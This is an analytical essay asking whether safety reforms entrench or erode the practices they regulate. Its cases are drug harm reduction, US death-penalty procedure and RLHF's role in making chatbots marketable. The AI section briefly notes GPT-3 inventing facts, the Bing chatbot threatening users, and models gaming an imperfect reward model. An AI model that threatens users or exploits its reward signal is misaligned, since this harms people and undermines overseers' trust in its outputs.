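Studies of naloxone that people actually received are more favourable. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* describes a comparison of towns in Massachusetts. Compared with towns that had trained nobody to use naloxone, opioid death rates were 27 per cent lower in towns that had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 and 46 per cent lower in towns that had trained more. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* reports that studies found no clear evidence of riskier behaviour among heroin users who had naloxone. One likely reason is that naloxone causes immediate withdrawal in people who are addicted, which is so unpleasant that few would plan on it.

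Doleac and Mukherjee never said their results were a reason to withdraw naloxone. Their 2021 revision, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, dropped "moral hazard" from the title and concluded that naloxone has "a clear and important role", though it may not reduce deaths much without other measures. A backfire now looks unlikely. A small rebound is still possible, but nobody has measured one convincingly.

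### Needle exchange, HIV and overdoses

Needle exchanges reduce new HIV infections among people who inject drugs by 58 per cent, according to an estimate cited in *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020). They do much less against hepatitis C, which spreads more easily. Research on the early programmes, which opened during the AIDS crisis, generally found that clients did not inject more and that exchanges did not attract new users. But *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) notes that many of those studies were small and relied on drug users' own reports.

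Packham, an economist, looked at official records instead. She traced 86 exchanges that opened in 79 American counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared changes in HIV diagnoses and opioid deaths there with changes in counties without an exchange. The table gives her estimates of the yearly effect.

| Counties | HIV diagnoses per 100,000 people | Opioid deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
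| All | −0.96 | +2.12 |
| Urban | −1.15 | +1.40 (not significant) |
| Rural | −0.31 (not significant) | +2.51 (significant only at the 10% level) |

The estimated rise in deaths is 21.6 per cent, or about three more people per county each year. If these estimates are right, the new exchanges backfired. Even if every HIV diagnosis were counted as a death, which overstates the harm now that HIV is treatable, the exchanges would have caused more than two deaths for each one they prevented.

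Packham suggests that exchanges made injecting cheaper and introduced users to each other, which exposed them to new sellers and stronger drugs. The extra deaths came mostly from fentanyl, in counties where the exchange opened in 2013 or later. Exchanges are also supposed to lead people into treatment, but at one in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1 per cent of clients accepted a referral.

The finding is hard to dismiss as an accident of method. Packham ran the analysis 105 ways, and the estimates showed an increase in deaths every time, statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in 76. The evidence for a difference between urban and rural counties is much weaker, because the margins of error overlap heavily. In her conclusion, Packham also puts the national toll at over 6,000 drug deaths, which looks far too high. Four extra deaths a year in each of 79 counties would come to about 2,500 over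 eight years, even if every exchange had been open from the start.

The HIV estimate looks too large as well. Her main estimate is a fall of about 15 per cent in all HIV diagnoses, yet she reports that injecting causes only about 10 per cent of cases nationally. Exchanges could cause a fall that large in places where injecting causes more of the infections, or by stopping injectors from infecting sexual partners. But the counties that opened exchanges may also have differed from the others in some way she did not measure, and then the estimate for deaths would be suspect too.

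*Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments* is the most detailed reply. McKenna wrote it for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supports harm reduction. She argues that officials may have opened exchanges because local health workers had noticed fentanyl arriving, in which case fentanyl would have caused both the new exchanges and the deaths. Packham found that death rates in the two groups of counties had moved together before the exchanges opened. That rules out a crisis that had been building for years, but not one that began when fentanyl arrived. Packham also compared counties within the same state, which accounts for fentanyl reaching some states earlier than others, but not for it reaching some counties earlier than others in the same state.

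McKenna's other objections are weaker. The data omit exchanges that had closed, which could bias the results, but Packham knew of only two closures. Many exchanges also lacked naloxone in those years, with only 55 per cent supplying it in a 2013 survey that Lambdin and colleagues cite. The lack of naloxone would explain why exchanges failed to reduce overdoses, but not why deaths rose.

So exchanges clearly reduce HIV, but it is still unclear whether they increased overdose deaths. Repeating the study with a measure of fentanyl in each county, such as police seizures, could help answer that. Any such effect might be smaller now that more exchanges give out naloxone with the needles.

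### Supervised consumption

Insite, the first officially approved supervised injection site in North America, opened in Vancouver in September 2003. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in overdose mortality*, compared overdose deaths before and after it opened. The death rate fell by 35 per cent within 500 metres of the site and by 9.3 per cent in the rest of the city. The difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

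A 35 per cent fall in deaths is large for such a small service. Insite had 12 seats in a neighbourhood with about 5,000 people who injected drugs, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Supervised Consumption Sites and Overdose Mortality*, and only about 5 per cent of the area's injections took place there. If those injections were as risky as the rest, preventing every death among them would have cut deaths by about 5 per cent. The site may have attracted the people most likely to overdose, or taught them to inject more safely elsewhere, but some of the measured fall was probably luck.

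Recent results are less impressive. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, found six studies from the years since fentanyl became dominant, all of them Canadian. The two best, one in British Columbia and one in Ontario, compared areas with and without sites, and neither found a significant effect on deaths province-wide. Some local results were better. Edmonton had about six fewer deaths a month after sites opened, and in Toronto the death rate within 500 metres of a site fell by 67 per cent, but neither study had a proper control group.

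Supervised drug use sites are safe for the people inside them. Between 2017 and 2024, staff at Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses, and nobody died on the premises. Many of those people would have survived without help, but if one in fifty would have died, the sites saved about 1,200 lives.

Too little drug use happens at these sites to affect a province's death rate much. In Ontario they cover less than 1 per cent of the occasions when someone is at risk of an overdose. If a site makes 1 per cent of drug use perfectly safe, a rise of about 1 per cent in the rest would cancel the gain. No province-wide study could reliably detect either change. Marshall and colleagues cite earlier research on Insite and similar sites that found no increase in injecting, so there is no evidence of such a rise.

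Neighbours worry more about crime. Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril (2023), in *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City*, compared the blocks around New York's two sites, which opened in November 2021, with those around 17 needle exchanges. They estimated that violent crime fell by 7.8 per cent and property crime rose by 2.1 per cent, but with only two sites, either figure could be off by 20 points or more. Drug arrests near the sites fell by 83 per cent because the police had agreed to leave clients alone. By February 2023 more than 2,300 people had made about 55,000 visits, and staff had treated over 700 overdoses without a death.

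*Toronto's Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime* (Panagiotoglou, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines several years of data on nine sites. Break-ins within 400 metres rose by about 50 per cent when a site opened, then fell by 1.2 per cent a month compared with the earlier trend. At that rate the increase would disappear after nearly three years. The increase came mainly from two of the nine sites, and it disappeared when the researchers looked only at the two years before and after each opening. Robberies and several kinds of theft declined over time. On this evidence, a site can increase burglary on a particular street, but it does not usually make a neighbourhood more dangerous.

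### Settled in Switzerland, reversed in Oregon

Switzerland has kept these services for more than thirty years. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, crowds bought and injected heroin openly in Zurich's Platzspitz park. The government responded with a policy that combined prevention, treatment, harm reduction and policing. Cities offered clean needles and supervised rooms, and from 1994 doctors prescribed heroin to some long-term addicts. Police cleared the park in 1992 and, in 1995, the disused railway station where the crowd had moved.

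In 1997 about 71 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to base drug policy on abstinence, and a year later 74 per cent rejected one to legalise drugs. In 2008, 68 per cent approved a permanent law that included heroin prescription, and on the same day 63 per cent voted against legalising cannabis. Harm reduction may signal approval of drug use, but it apparently did not persuade most Swiss voters to support legalisation.

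Nordt and Stohler estimated in 2006 that the number of new heroin users in Zurich had fallen from 850 in 1990 to 150 in 2002. They suggested that medical treatment had made heroin look like a drug for sick people rather than legitimizing it. Fashion and policing may also have contributed, but given the size of the fall, safer use is unlikely to have caused a large increase.

Oregon went further and moved faster. In November 2020, 58 per cent of its voters approved Measure 110, which replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a $100 fine. People could avoid the fine by phoning a hotline for a health screening, but few did, and the promised money for treatment arrived late. As public drug use and overdoses became more visible, support for the measure fell sharply. In March 2024 the legislature voted to make possession a crime again from September.

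Decriminalisation removes a punishment but does not make the drugs safer, so we can learn little from its failure about naloxone or clean needles. Researchers also disagree about whether it increased overdose deaths. Spencer (2023) estimated that Oregon's Measure 110 caused 182 extra deaths in 2021. Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found no effect after accounting for fentanyl, which reached the state at about the same time. The same overlap with fentanyl complicates the studies of naloxone laws and new needle exchanges.

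British Columbia tried a more limited version. A three-year pilot that began in January 2023 let adults carry up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs without facing arrest. After complaints about drug use in parks and hospitals, the federal government restored the ban in most public places in May 2024 at the province's request. The province let the pilot lapse in January 2026.

The reaction also led two Canadian provinces to close supervised drug-use sites. An Ontario law passed in December 2024 banned these sites within 200 metres of schools and child-care centres, so ten had to close by the end of March 2025. Nine of them became treatment and housing centres that may not supervise drug use or give out needles. Alberta closed the site in Red Deer the same month.

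Needle exchanges spread in the United States but never became secure. By June 2022, 38 states allowed them, according to *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* (McKenna, 2025), and there were about 414 programmes. The paper also describes several states and towns that have moved to restrict or repeal them. Scott County, Indiana, opened an exchange in 2015 during an HIV outbreak, and its commissioners voted to close it in 2021, once the outbreak was under control. R Street's *Why States Should Think Twice Before Banning SSPs* cites a model in which closing that exchange would raise new HIV cases 60 per cent above the expected level within five years. It also reports that when Pueblo, Colorado, banned exchanges, the supply of naloxone there fell immediately.

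In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order cutting federal funding for harm reduction. *We Need to Double Down on Harm Reduction*, a Common Dreams opinion piece opposing it, notes that the order treated naloxone separately. Researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz modelled cuts to needle exchanges and projected 39,600 additional deaths over five years in the worst case. *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City*, published in February 2026, reports that the United States had only three publicly recognised supervised drug-use sites, two in New York and one in Providence, Rhode Island, while Europe, Canada and Australia had more than 200.

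Naloxone is the exception. Every state had widened access by mid-2017, and in 2023 the federal government allowed shops to sell the naloxone spray Narcan without a prescription. Police officers carry it, parents keep it at home, and companies profit from selling it. Needle exchanges have few such allies. California's egg farmers came to defend the hen rules because they had paid for new buildings. No industry has made a similar investment in clean needles, and most people who use them have little political power.

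Switzerland kept to a middle course, while Oregon and British Columbia went further and then pulled back. This record doesn't fit well with either the hope or the fear that drug policy, once loosened, will keep loosening. Swiss police cleared the open drug scenes while health workers were setting up services, whereas Oregon ended penalties before the new treatment money arrived. That may explain why the Swiss policy lasted, though three cases are too few to be sure.

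### People who don't want to end drug use

Many supporters of harm reduction want to reduce the damage that drugs do "rather than drug use itself", in the words of a definition quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management*. Others hope that clients will eventually stop, and refer them to treatment, but do not make stopping a condition of help. If people still inject heroin in thirty years but rarely die of it, most harm reducers would call that a success. Someone who wants to end hen farming would not call another thirty years of it a success, even if the hens were comfortable.

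This changes how to interpret an increase in users. If 1,000 people go on using opioids for ten years, and each has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year, 817 are alive at the end. If naloxone halves that risk, 904 are. The number of users is then 11 per cent higher, although nobody has started using and nobody uses more. For harm reducers, keeping those extra 87 people alive is the purpose of the policy, but a study that measured only the amount of drug use would count their survival as a harm.

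Some supporters would keep naloxone available even if it backfired. *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that it would be wrong to deny one person a life-saving drug because of how other people might behave. Animal-rights campaigners who refuse to bargain over cages also put a principle above reducing total harm, although theirs leads them to reject the safer version of the practice.

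Heroin was also already illegal when the first needle exchange opened, so clean needles could not delay a ban and could at most make people less willing to enforce the existing one. A heroin dealer cannot advertise the local supervised site the way an egg company can advertise a cage-free barn. Most of the risk of using drugs also falls on the people who choose to use them, which is not true of the risks to hens or to people whom an AI system might harm.

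Drug policy is therefore a fair test of whether safety measures lead people to take more risks, but not of whether they keep a legal industry alive. Apart from Packham's result, the evidence mostly suggests that they don't increase risk-taking. Zurich offers little reassurance to opponents of a legal industry, since the services there worked as intended and some people still use heroin.

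## Court rules for the death penalty in the United States

The American death penalty is a better test than drug policy of whether reforms help a legal practice survive. Just over half the states still allow it, and prosecutors, juries and governors decide every year how much to use it. Since the 1970s they have had to follow detailed Supreme Court rules meant to make death sentences less arbitrary. The law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker argued in 1995 that those rules had strengthened the death penalty, but by 2012 they thought the rules were helping to destroy it.

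### How executions stopped and started again

In the 1960s lawyers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, challenged death sentences across the country on every constitutional ground they could find. By 1967 they had stopped executions. In 1972, in *Furman v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws by five votes to four. Those laws let juries impose death for many crimes without guidance, and juries chose it in only a small fraction of cases, with no consistent way of picking out the worst. But only two justices thought the punishment was always unconstitutional, so states could write new death penalty laws.

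Thirty-five states passed new laws. In 1976 the Court struck down two that made death mandatory for certain crimes and upheld three that guided the jury's choice. Under the approved procedure, after a jury finds someone guilty of murder, the court holds a second hearing on the sentence. The prosecution must prove at least one "aggravating factor", such as killing for money, and the defence may present anything in the defendant's life that might justify mercy. Executions resumed in January 1977.

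Other Western democracies were abolishing the death penalty in these decades. Steiker and Steiker (2012) note in *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* that only the United States regulated it instead.

### A gentler method

Oklahoma adopted lethal injection in 1977, Texas first used it in 1982, and nearly every other state with the death penalty followed. The aim was to kill with as little pain and visible injury as possible. States had made similar changes before. In the nineteenth century they moved hangings from public squares into prisons, and from 1890 many replaced hanging with the electric chair and later the gas chamber.

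Steiker and Steiker think these older reforms mostly helped the death penalty fit modern tastes. Several states hid executions from the public while their legislatures were seriously considering abolition. The historian Stuart Banner found that some later opponents regretted this change because they believed supporters of the death penalty had used it to placate much of the opposition.

Concealing executions did not always protect the death penalty. An 1889 Minnesota law required executions to be held in the early hours with very few witnesses. In 1906 a sheriff misjudged the length of the rope, and deputies had to hold William Williams in position while he strangled. Newspapers published the story and paid fines for it. The governor called for abolition, and the legislature abolished the death penalty in 1911.

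Lethal injection looks calmer than hanging but goes wrong more often. The political scientist Austin Sarat, who studied American executions from 1890 to 2010, classed about 7 per cent of lethal injections as botched, compared with 3 per cent of hangings and 2 per cent of electrocutions. Lethal injection also made states dependent on drug companies, many of which now refuse to supply them. According to the Sentience Institute, the campaign against the death penalty is one of several that suggest companies give up a product most easily when it brings in little of their profit.

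In July 2026 Tennessee's governor said that executions would go ahead unchanged despite a recent botched one (Death Penalty Information Center, *Tennessee Gov. Bill Lee Says Lethal Injection Executions Will Proceed as Scheduled*, 2026). On 30 September the state tried to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of the drug. A Gallup poll taken afterwards found 49 per cent support for the death penalty, the lowest since 1971 (Miller and Mesa, *Map of States With Most Executions*, 2026). Support was only three points lower than a year earlier, and the drop could be chance. A Pew survey in July had found 66 per cent support, up from 60 per cent in 2021 (Lotz, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026).

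### The 1995 argument

The Steikers argued in a 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article that the Court's rules changed little but made the system look careful. A legislature could follow the rules and still list so many aggravating factors that most murders qualified for the death penalty. In 1987 the Court considered a study of Georgia cases by David Baldus and colleagues, which found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for killing a white person as for killing a black person. The Court upheld the death sentence it was reviewing anyway. But it reversed many others and wrote long, intricate opinions, so the public got the impression that judges were supervising the system closely, perhaps too closely.

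The Steikers thought this impression eased the consciences of everyone involved. Jurors could feel that the law had made the decision, and judges and governors could assume that someone else was checking. Their evidence is fairly good for governors, who spared far fewer condemned prisoners in the two decades after 1972 than before, apparently because they left the matter to the courts. But the courts mostly reviewed procedure and tended not to ask whether a particular execution was justified.

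The law professor Robert Weisberg had suggested in 1983 how court rules might make jurors more willing to impose a death sentence. He compared formal sentencing instructions to the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, whose calm authority led volunteers to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. The Supreme Court recognised a similar danger in 1985, when it overturned a death sentence because the prosecutor had misled jurors into thinking that an appeal court would decide whether death was the right punishment.

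The Capital Jury Project interviewed 1,198 people who had served on 353 capital juries in 14 states. About half said they had decided on the punishment before the sentencing hearing, the part of the trial that the Court had designed to guide them. Many wrongly believed that the law required death if the murder was especially brutal or the defendant was likely to be dangerous in the future. When researchers asked who was most responsible for the sentence, about eight in ten chose the defendant or the law, and few chose the jury or themselves.

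These interviews show that jurors did not feel fully responsible, but they do not show that the Court's rules caused this. Nobody interviewed a comparable group of jurors from before 1972, and people who sentence someone to death have always had a motive to place the responsibility elsewhere.

The timing also weakens the argument that the rules reassured the public. Gallup found that 42 per cent of Americans supported the death penalty in 1966 and 66 per cent in April 1976, three months before the Court approved the new procedures. American courts imposed 298 death sentences in 1975, nearly as many as in the peak years of the 1990s, although some came under mandatory laws that left juries no choice of sentence. Rising crime and anger at the 1972 decision had therefore revived the death penalty before the rules could have reassured the public. Support kept rising, to 80 per cent in 1994, and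 the rules may have contributed.

The Sentience Institute, which compares these reforms with animal-welfare reforms, gives a clearer example of a reform with unintended effects. The American Law Institute, a body of leading lawyers, wrote a model sentencing law that seems to have been meant to challenge capital punishment, but after 1972 states used it to write and defend new death penalty laws. The American Law Institute withdrew that part of its model code in 2009, after commissioning a critical report from the Steikers.

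### How the rules became a burden

By 2012 the Steikers still believed that the rules had helped the death penalty at first, but they thought the later damage to it was much greater and came mostly from the work needed to apply the rules.

States once executed people within weeks or months of the sentence. Appeals lengthened the wait to years or decades, and the number of prisoners on death row grew from about 600 in the late 1960s to more than 3,500 in 1999. An execution twenty years after the crime is harder to defend as a deterrent or as retribution. The delay also gave lawyers time to prove that some prisoners were innocent.

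**Specialist lawyers.** Before the 1970s, a court usually appointed a general lawyer, who focused on whether the defendant was guilty. Because the Supreme Court required juries to consider reasons for mercy, defence teams began to investigate a client's childhood, health, schooling and work. Guidelines from the American Bar Association, the main lawyers' organisation, now call for every team to include an investigator and a specialist in such evidence. Hundreds of these professionals share research and legal arguments, so defence teams soon repeat a successful challenge in other states.

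Capital cases cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as similar cases without a death penalty, according to studies cited in the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025). Steiker and Steiker cite an estimate that California paid an extra $100,663 a year for each of its 713 death-row prisoners, or about $71 million in total. Cost is now one of the main arguments for repeal, and it can persuade people who have no moral objection to executions. People used to cite cost in favor of the death penalty, arguing that execution saved the expense of feeding a prisoner for life.

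Even an attempt to speed up executions added to the burden. In 1996 Congress limited federal courts' power to review state death sentences and offered a faster process to states that provided lawyers for prisoners' later appeals. Several states began paying for lawyers, partly to qualify. When the Steikers wrote in 2012, no state had yet been granted the faster process.

### Fifty years of sentences and executions

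The table gives figures for selected years, mostly from the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group critical of how states use the death penalty.

| Year | New death sentences | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 233 | 0 |
| 1977 | 137 | 1 |
| 1996 | 315 | 45 |
| 1999 | 279 | 98 |
| 2011 | 78 | 43 |
| 2015 | 49 | 28 |
| 2021 | 18 | 11 |
| 2024 | 26 | 25 |
| 2025 | 23 | 47 |
| 2026 | no full-year figure yet | 39 by 20 November |

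In 1999, executions were at a record high and death row was about seven times as large as in 1976. By 2021, with the Court's basic procedure still in place, death sentences had fallen by 94 per cent from their peak and executions by 89 per cent. A reform can therefore help a practice survive at first and weaken it later. The Court's approval could reassure people as soon as it ruled, but the costs built up slowly. States paid defence lawyers poorly into the early 1990s, thorough investigation of defendants' lives did not become normal until late that decade, and the Supreme Court did not overturn a death sentence for inadequate defence until 2000. California's pork rules have been fully in force for less than three years, so it may be too early to judge their long-term effect.

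The total number of executions is less favourable to the reform than the fall in death sentences. States and the federal government have executed about 1,690 people since 1976, nearly two-thirds of them since 2000, when death sentences were already falling. If the Court had abolished the death penalty in 1976 and the decision had lasted, none of them would have been executed. But 35 states had just rewritten their laws to keep the death penalty, so they might well have found a way to bring it back.

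### Other explanations for the fall

The drop in murders directly explains about a third of the fall in death sentences. Between 1996 and 2011, murders fell by about a quarter, from roughly 19,600 to 14,600, while death sentences fell by three-quarters. If juries had kept imposing death at the same rate per murder, there would have been about 234 sentences in 2011 instead of 78. Fewer murders may also have reduced death sentences indirectly, because people who feel safer may be less keen on harsh punishment.

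Proof that innocent people were on death row also damaged confidence in the system. More than 200 condemned prisoners have been exonerated since 1973, according to Lotz. DNA testing would have arrived without the Supreme Court's rulings, but if states had still executed people within months, many of these prisoners would have died before anyone could clear them.

Steiker and Steiker think the most important cause of the decline in death sentences was probably life imprisonment without parole, which hardly existed before the 1970s. It lets a jury spare a murderer without worrying about a later release. A few states introduced it in response to the 1972 decision, but it spread mainly because politicians wanted longer sentences for many crimes. If the Steikers are right, the biggest cause of the decline was mostly independent of the Court's rules, which weakens their case. But life without parole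 can't explain the whole decline, because Texas prosecutors resisted it until 2005, and death sentences there had already been falling for several years.

Virginia offers some evidence that specialist lawyers reduce death sentences. The state had abolished parole in 1995, and from 2002 it opened regional offices of lawyers who defended only capital cases. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett credits those offices with much of the decline in death sentences that followed. No Virginia jury imposed a death sentence after 2011, and in 2021 the state became the first in the South to abolish the death penalty. One state is weak evidence, but comparing states that opened such offices in different years could separate their effect from that of falling crime.

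The Court's rules alone did not determine the result. Texas and California follow the same federal rules, yet since 1976 Texas has executed about 600 people and California 13.

### Record executions in Florida

Executions rose from 25 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. In *The Death Penalty in 2025*, the Death Penalty Information Center notes that juries had sentenced these men to death a generation or more earlier, and that some of them could not legally receive a death sentence today. New sentences show more about current attitudes than executions do. Of the more than 50 juries that decided sentences in capital cases in 2025, most chose life, even though the courts had excluded anyone who opposed the death penalty on principle.

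The increase also depends heavily on one governor, Ron DeSantis of Florida. His state carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025 and another 20 in 2026 by 19 November. Miller and Mesa count 153 executions nationally from the start of 2022 to that date, 114 of them before 2026, which leaves 39 for 2026. Other states had therefore executed 19 people in 2026 by then, compared with 28 in all of 2025.

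Slow appeals helped make Florida's record possible by leaving the state with many prisoners whom earlier juries had sentenced to death. It still has roughly 250 people on death row and adds about five a year, so in principle it could keep executing 20 a year for more than a decade even if new death sentences don't increase. In California, which also has a backlog, Governor Gavin Newsom announced plans on 5 November 2026 to commute more than 500 death sentences to life without parole, although the state's supreme court must approve 382 of the commutations.

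## The training that made chatbots fit to sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known safety technique in AI, cost little and made chatbots much easier to use, whereas court procedures made executions slower and more expensive. RLHF grew out of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and critics now cite it as the clearest case of safety work that helped a dangerous technology spread.

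OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, to predict the next word in text from the internet, not to follow users' instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. It also invented facts and sometimes produced abusive text.

### Learning from comparisons

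*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, from best to worst. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
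3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

If the reward model gives two answers scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and two points 88 per cent. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to train on, so a small team could produce a lot of training data. Once trained, the reward model could score new answers without anyone reading them.

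But the reward model copies the contractors' taste imperfectly. A language model trained too hard against it will find answers that score well and that people dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by step 1:

training score = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

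The method served both safety and sales because one set of rankings covered everything people might dislike in an answer, including insults, invented facts and missing the point. These aims sometimes conflicted, for instance when a user asked for something harmful. In those cases, OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

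Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85 per cent of the time. The final version of this training used less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

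The training made InstructGPT a much better product for customers, but the gains in safety for the public were smaller and less consistent. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the request told it to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and far more when a user asked for toxic ones. It was also no less biased than GPT-3.

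### From a tool for developers to a billion users

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced in January 2022 that InstructGPT had become the default for developers who paid to use the company's models. It was the company's first use of its alignment research in a product. OpenAI said it had worked to keep the training from weakening the model at other tasks, because people are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes a model worse at things they care about.

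ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", though it warned that the chatbot would still sometimes follow harmful instructions. The company presented the safety gain as part of the case for releasing the product.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). In 2026 CTV News reported that OpenAI had passed a billion active users, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Earlier that year OpenAI said businesses provided more than 40 per cent of its revenue.

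Growth on this scale can easily cancel a safety gain. Cutting the rate of invented facts from 41 to 21 per cent nearly halves it, but by the break-even formula, the total number of invented facts returns to its earlier level once people use the model about twice as much. The number of weekly users grew eightfold between 2023 and October 2025. If each person asked as many questions as before, the error rate would have had to fall by seven-eighths to keep the number of errors constant. Later models did improve, and one invented fact usually does little damage. For people who fear a catastrophe from more powerful models, the growth matters mainly because it helps pay for building them.

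### How much did RLHF hasten the race?

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't get far with the harder problems of alignment until they have built the basic solution. He thought few people would listen to a warning that RLHF would fail on very capable systems if nobody had tried it on ordinary ones. He added that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same methods.

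Christiano thought the commercial effect was small. He believed that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, that companies could fix the obvious faults in cruder ways, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered for profits. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at following instructions, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people keep hating taxes. He added that if the public underestimated AI for longer, investment might later rise more abruptly.

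Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled by this. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect as equal to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. He added that Anthropic, which had many of the same people as OpenAI, was the only other organization to have set up RLHF since GPT-3 came out. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

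Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less about the amount of money than about its cause. Habryka counted all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 per cent. They then estimated how much sooner ChatGPT would bring about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

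| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | It was built for conversation and easy to try, and people had underestimated existing models | Mostly RLHF |
| What would have happened without RLHF | A chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect | Such a chatbot would have been much harder to control and to sell |
| Who else would have developed it | Other researchers, when it became profitable | Probably nobody for some time |
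| How much sooner general AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so on his figures the technique saved at least four to eight weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI. He also worried that competition between more and larger companies would make regulation harder.

Two comparisons offer evidence about what would have happened without RLHF. In 2022 OpenAI released a version of its model trained to imitate highly rated answers, then one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the RLHF version was only modestly better, but the two may also have been trained on different data. The other is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without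 RLHF, and Habryka called it "economically unviable". Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Microsoft kept the chatbot running but limited the length of conversations.

One participant suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. This would reconcile the two comparisons. It would also make the safety gain the commercial advantage, because a large company worries most about the worst things its chatbot might say.

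Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, thought Christiano had weakened his own defence, because if others would soon have developed RLHF, his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner. That is fair, but it means the benefit was also a head start, which he conceded was less useful than he had hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to work on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have waited for those models and worked on something else in the meantime.

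I would not put much weight on anyone's number of weeks.

 Both men were guessing, and the answer depends on which products other companies would have launched and when, which nobody can observe.

### What safety scores measure

If one safety technique improved the product this much, other research labelled as safety might also be capability research. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* tested this by checking whether the AI models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. Its researchers, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models. The score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

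They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40 per cent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

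| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
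| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

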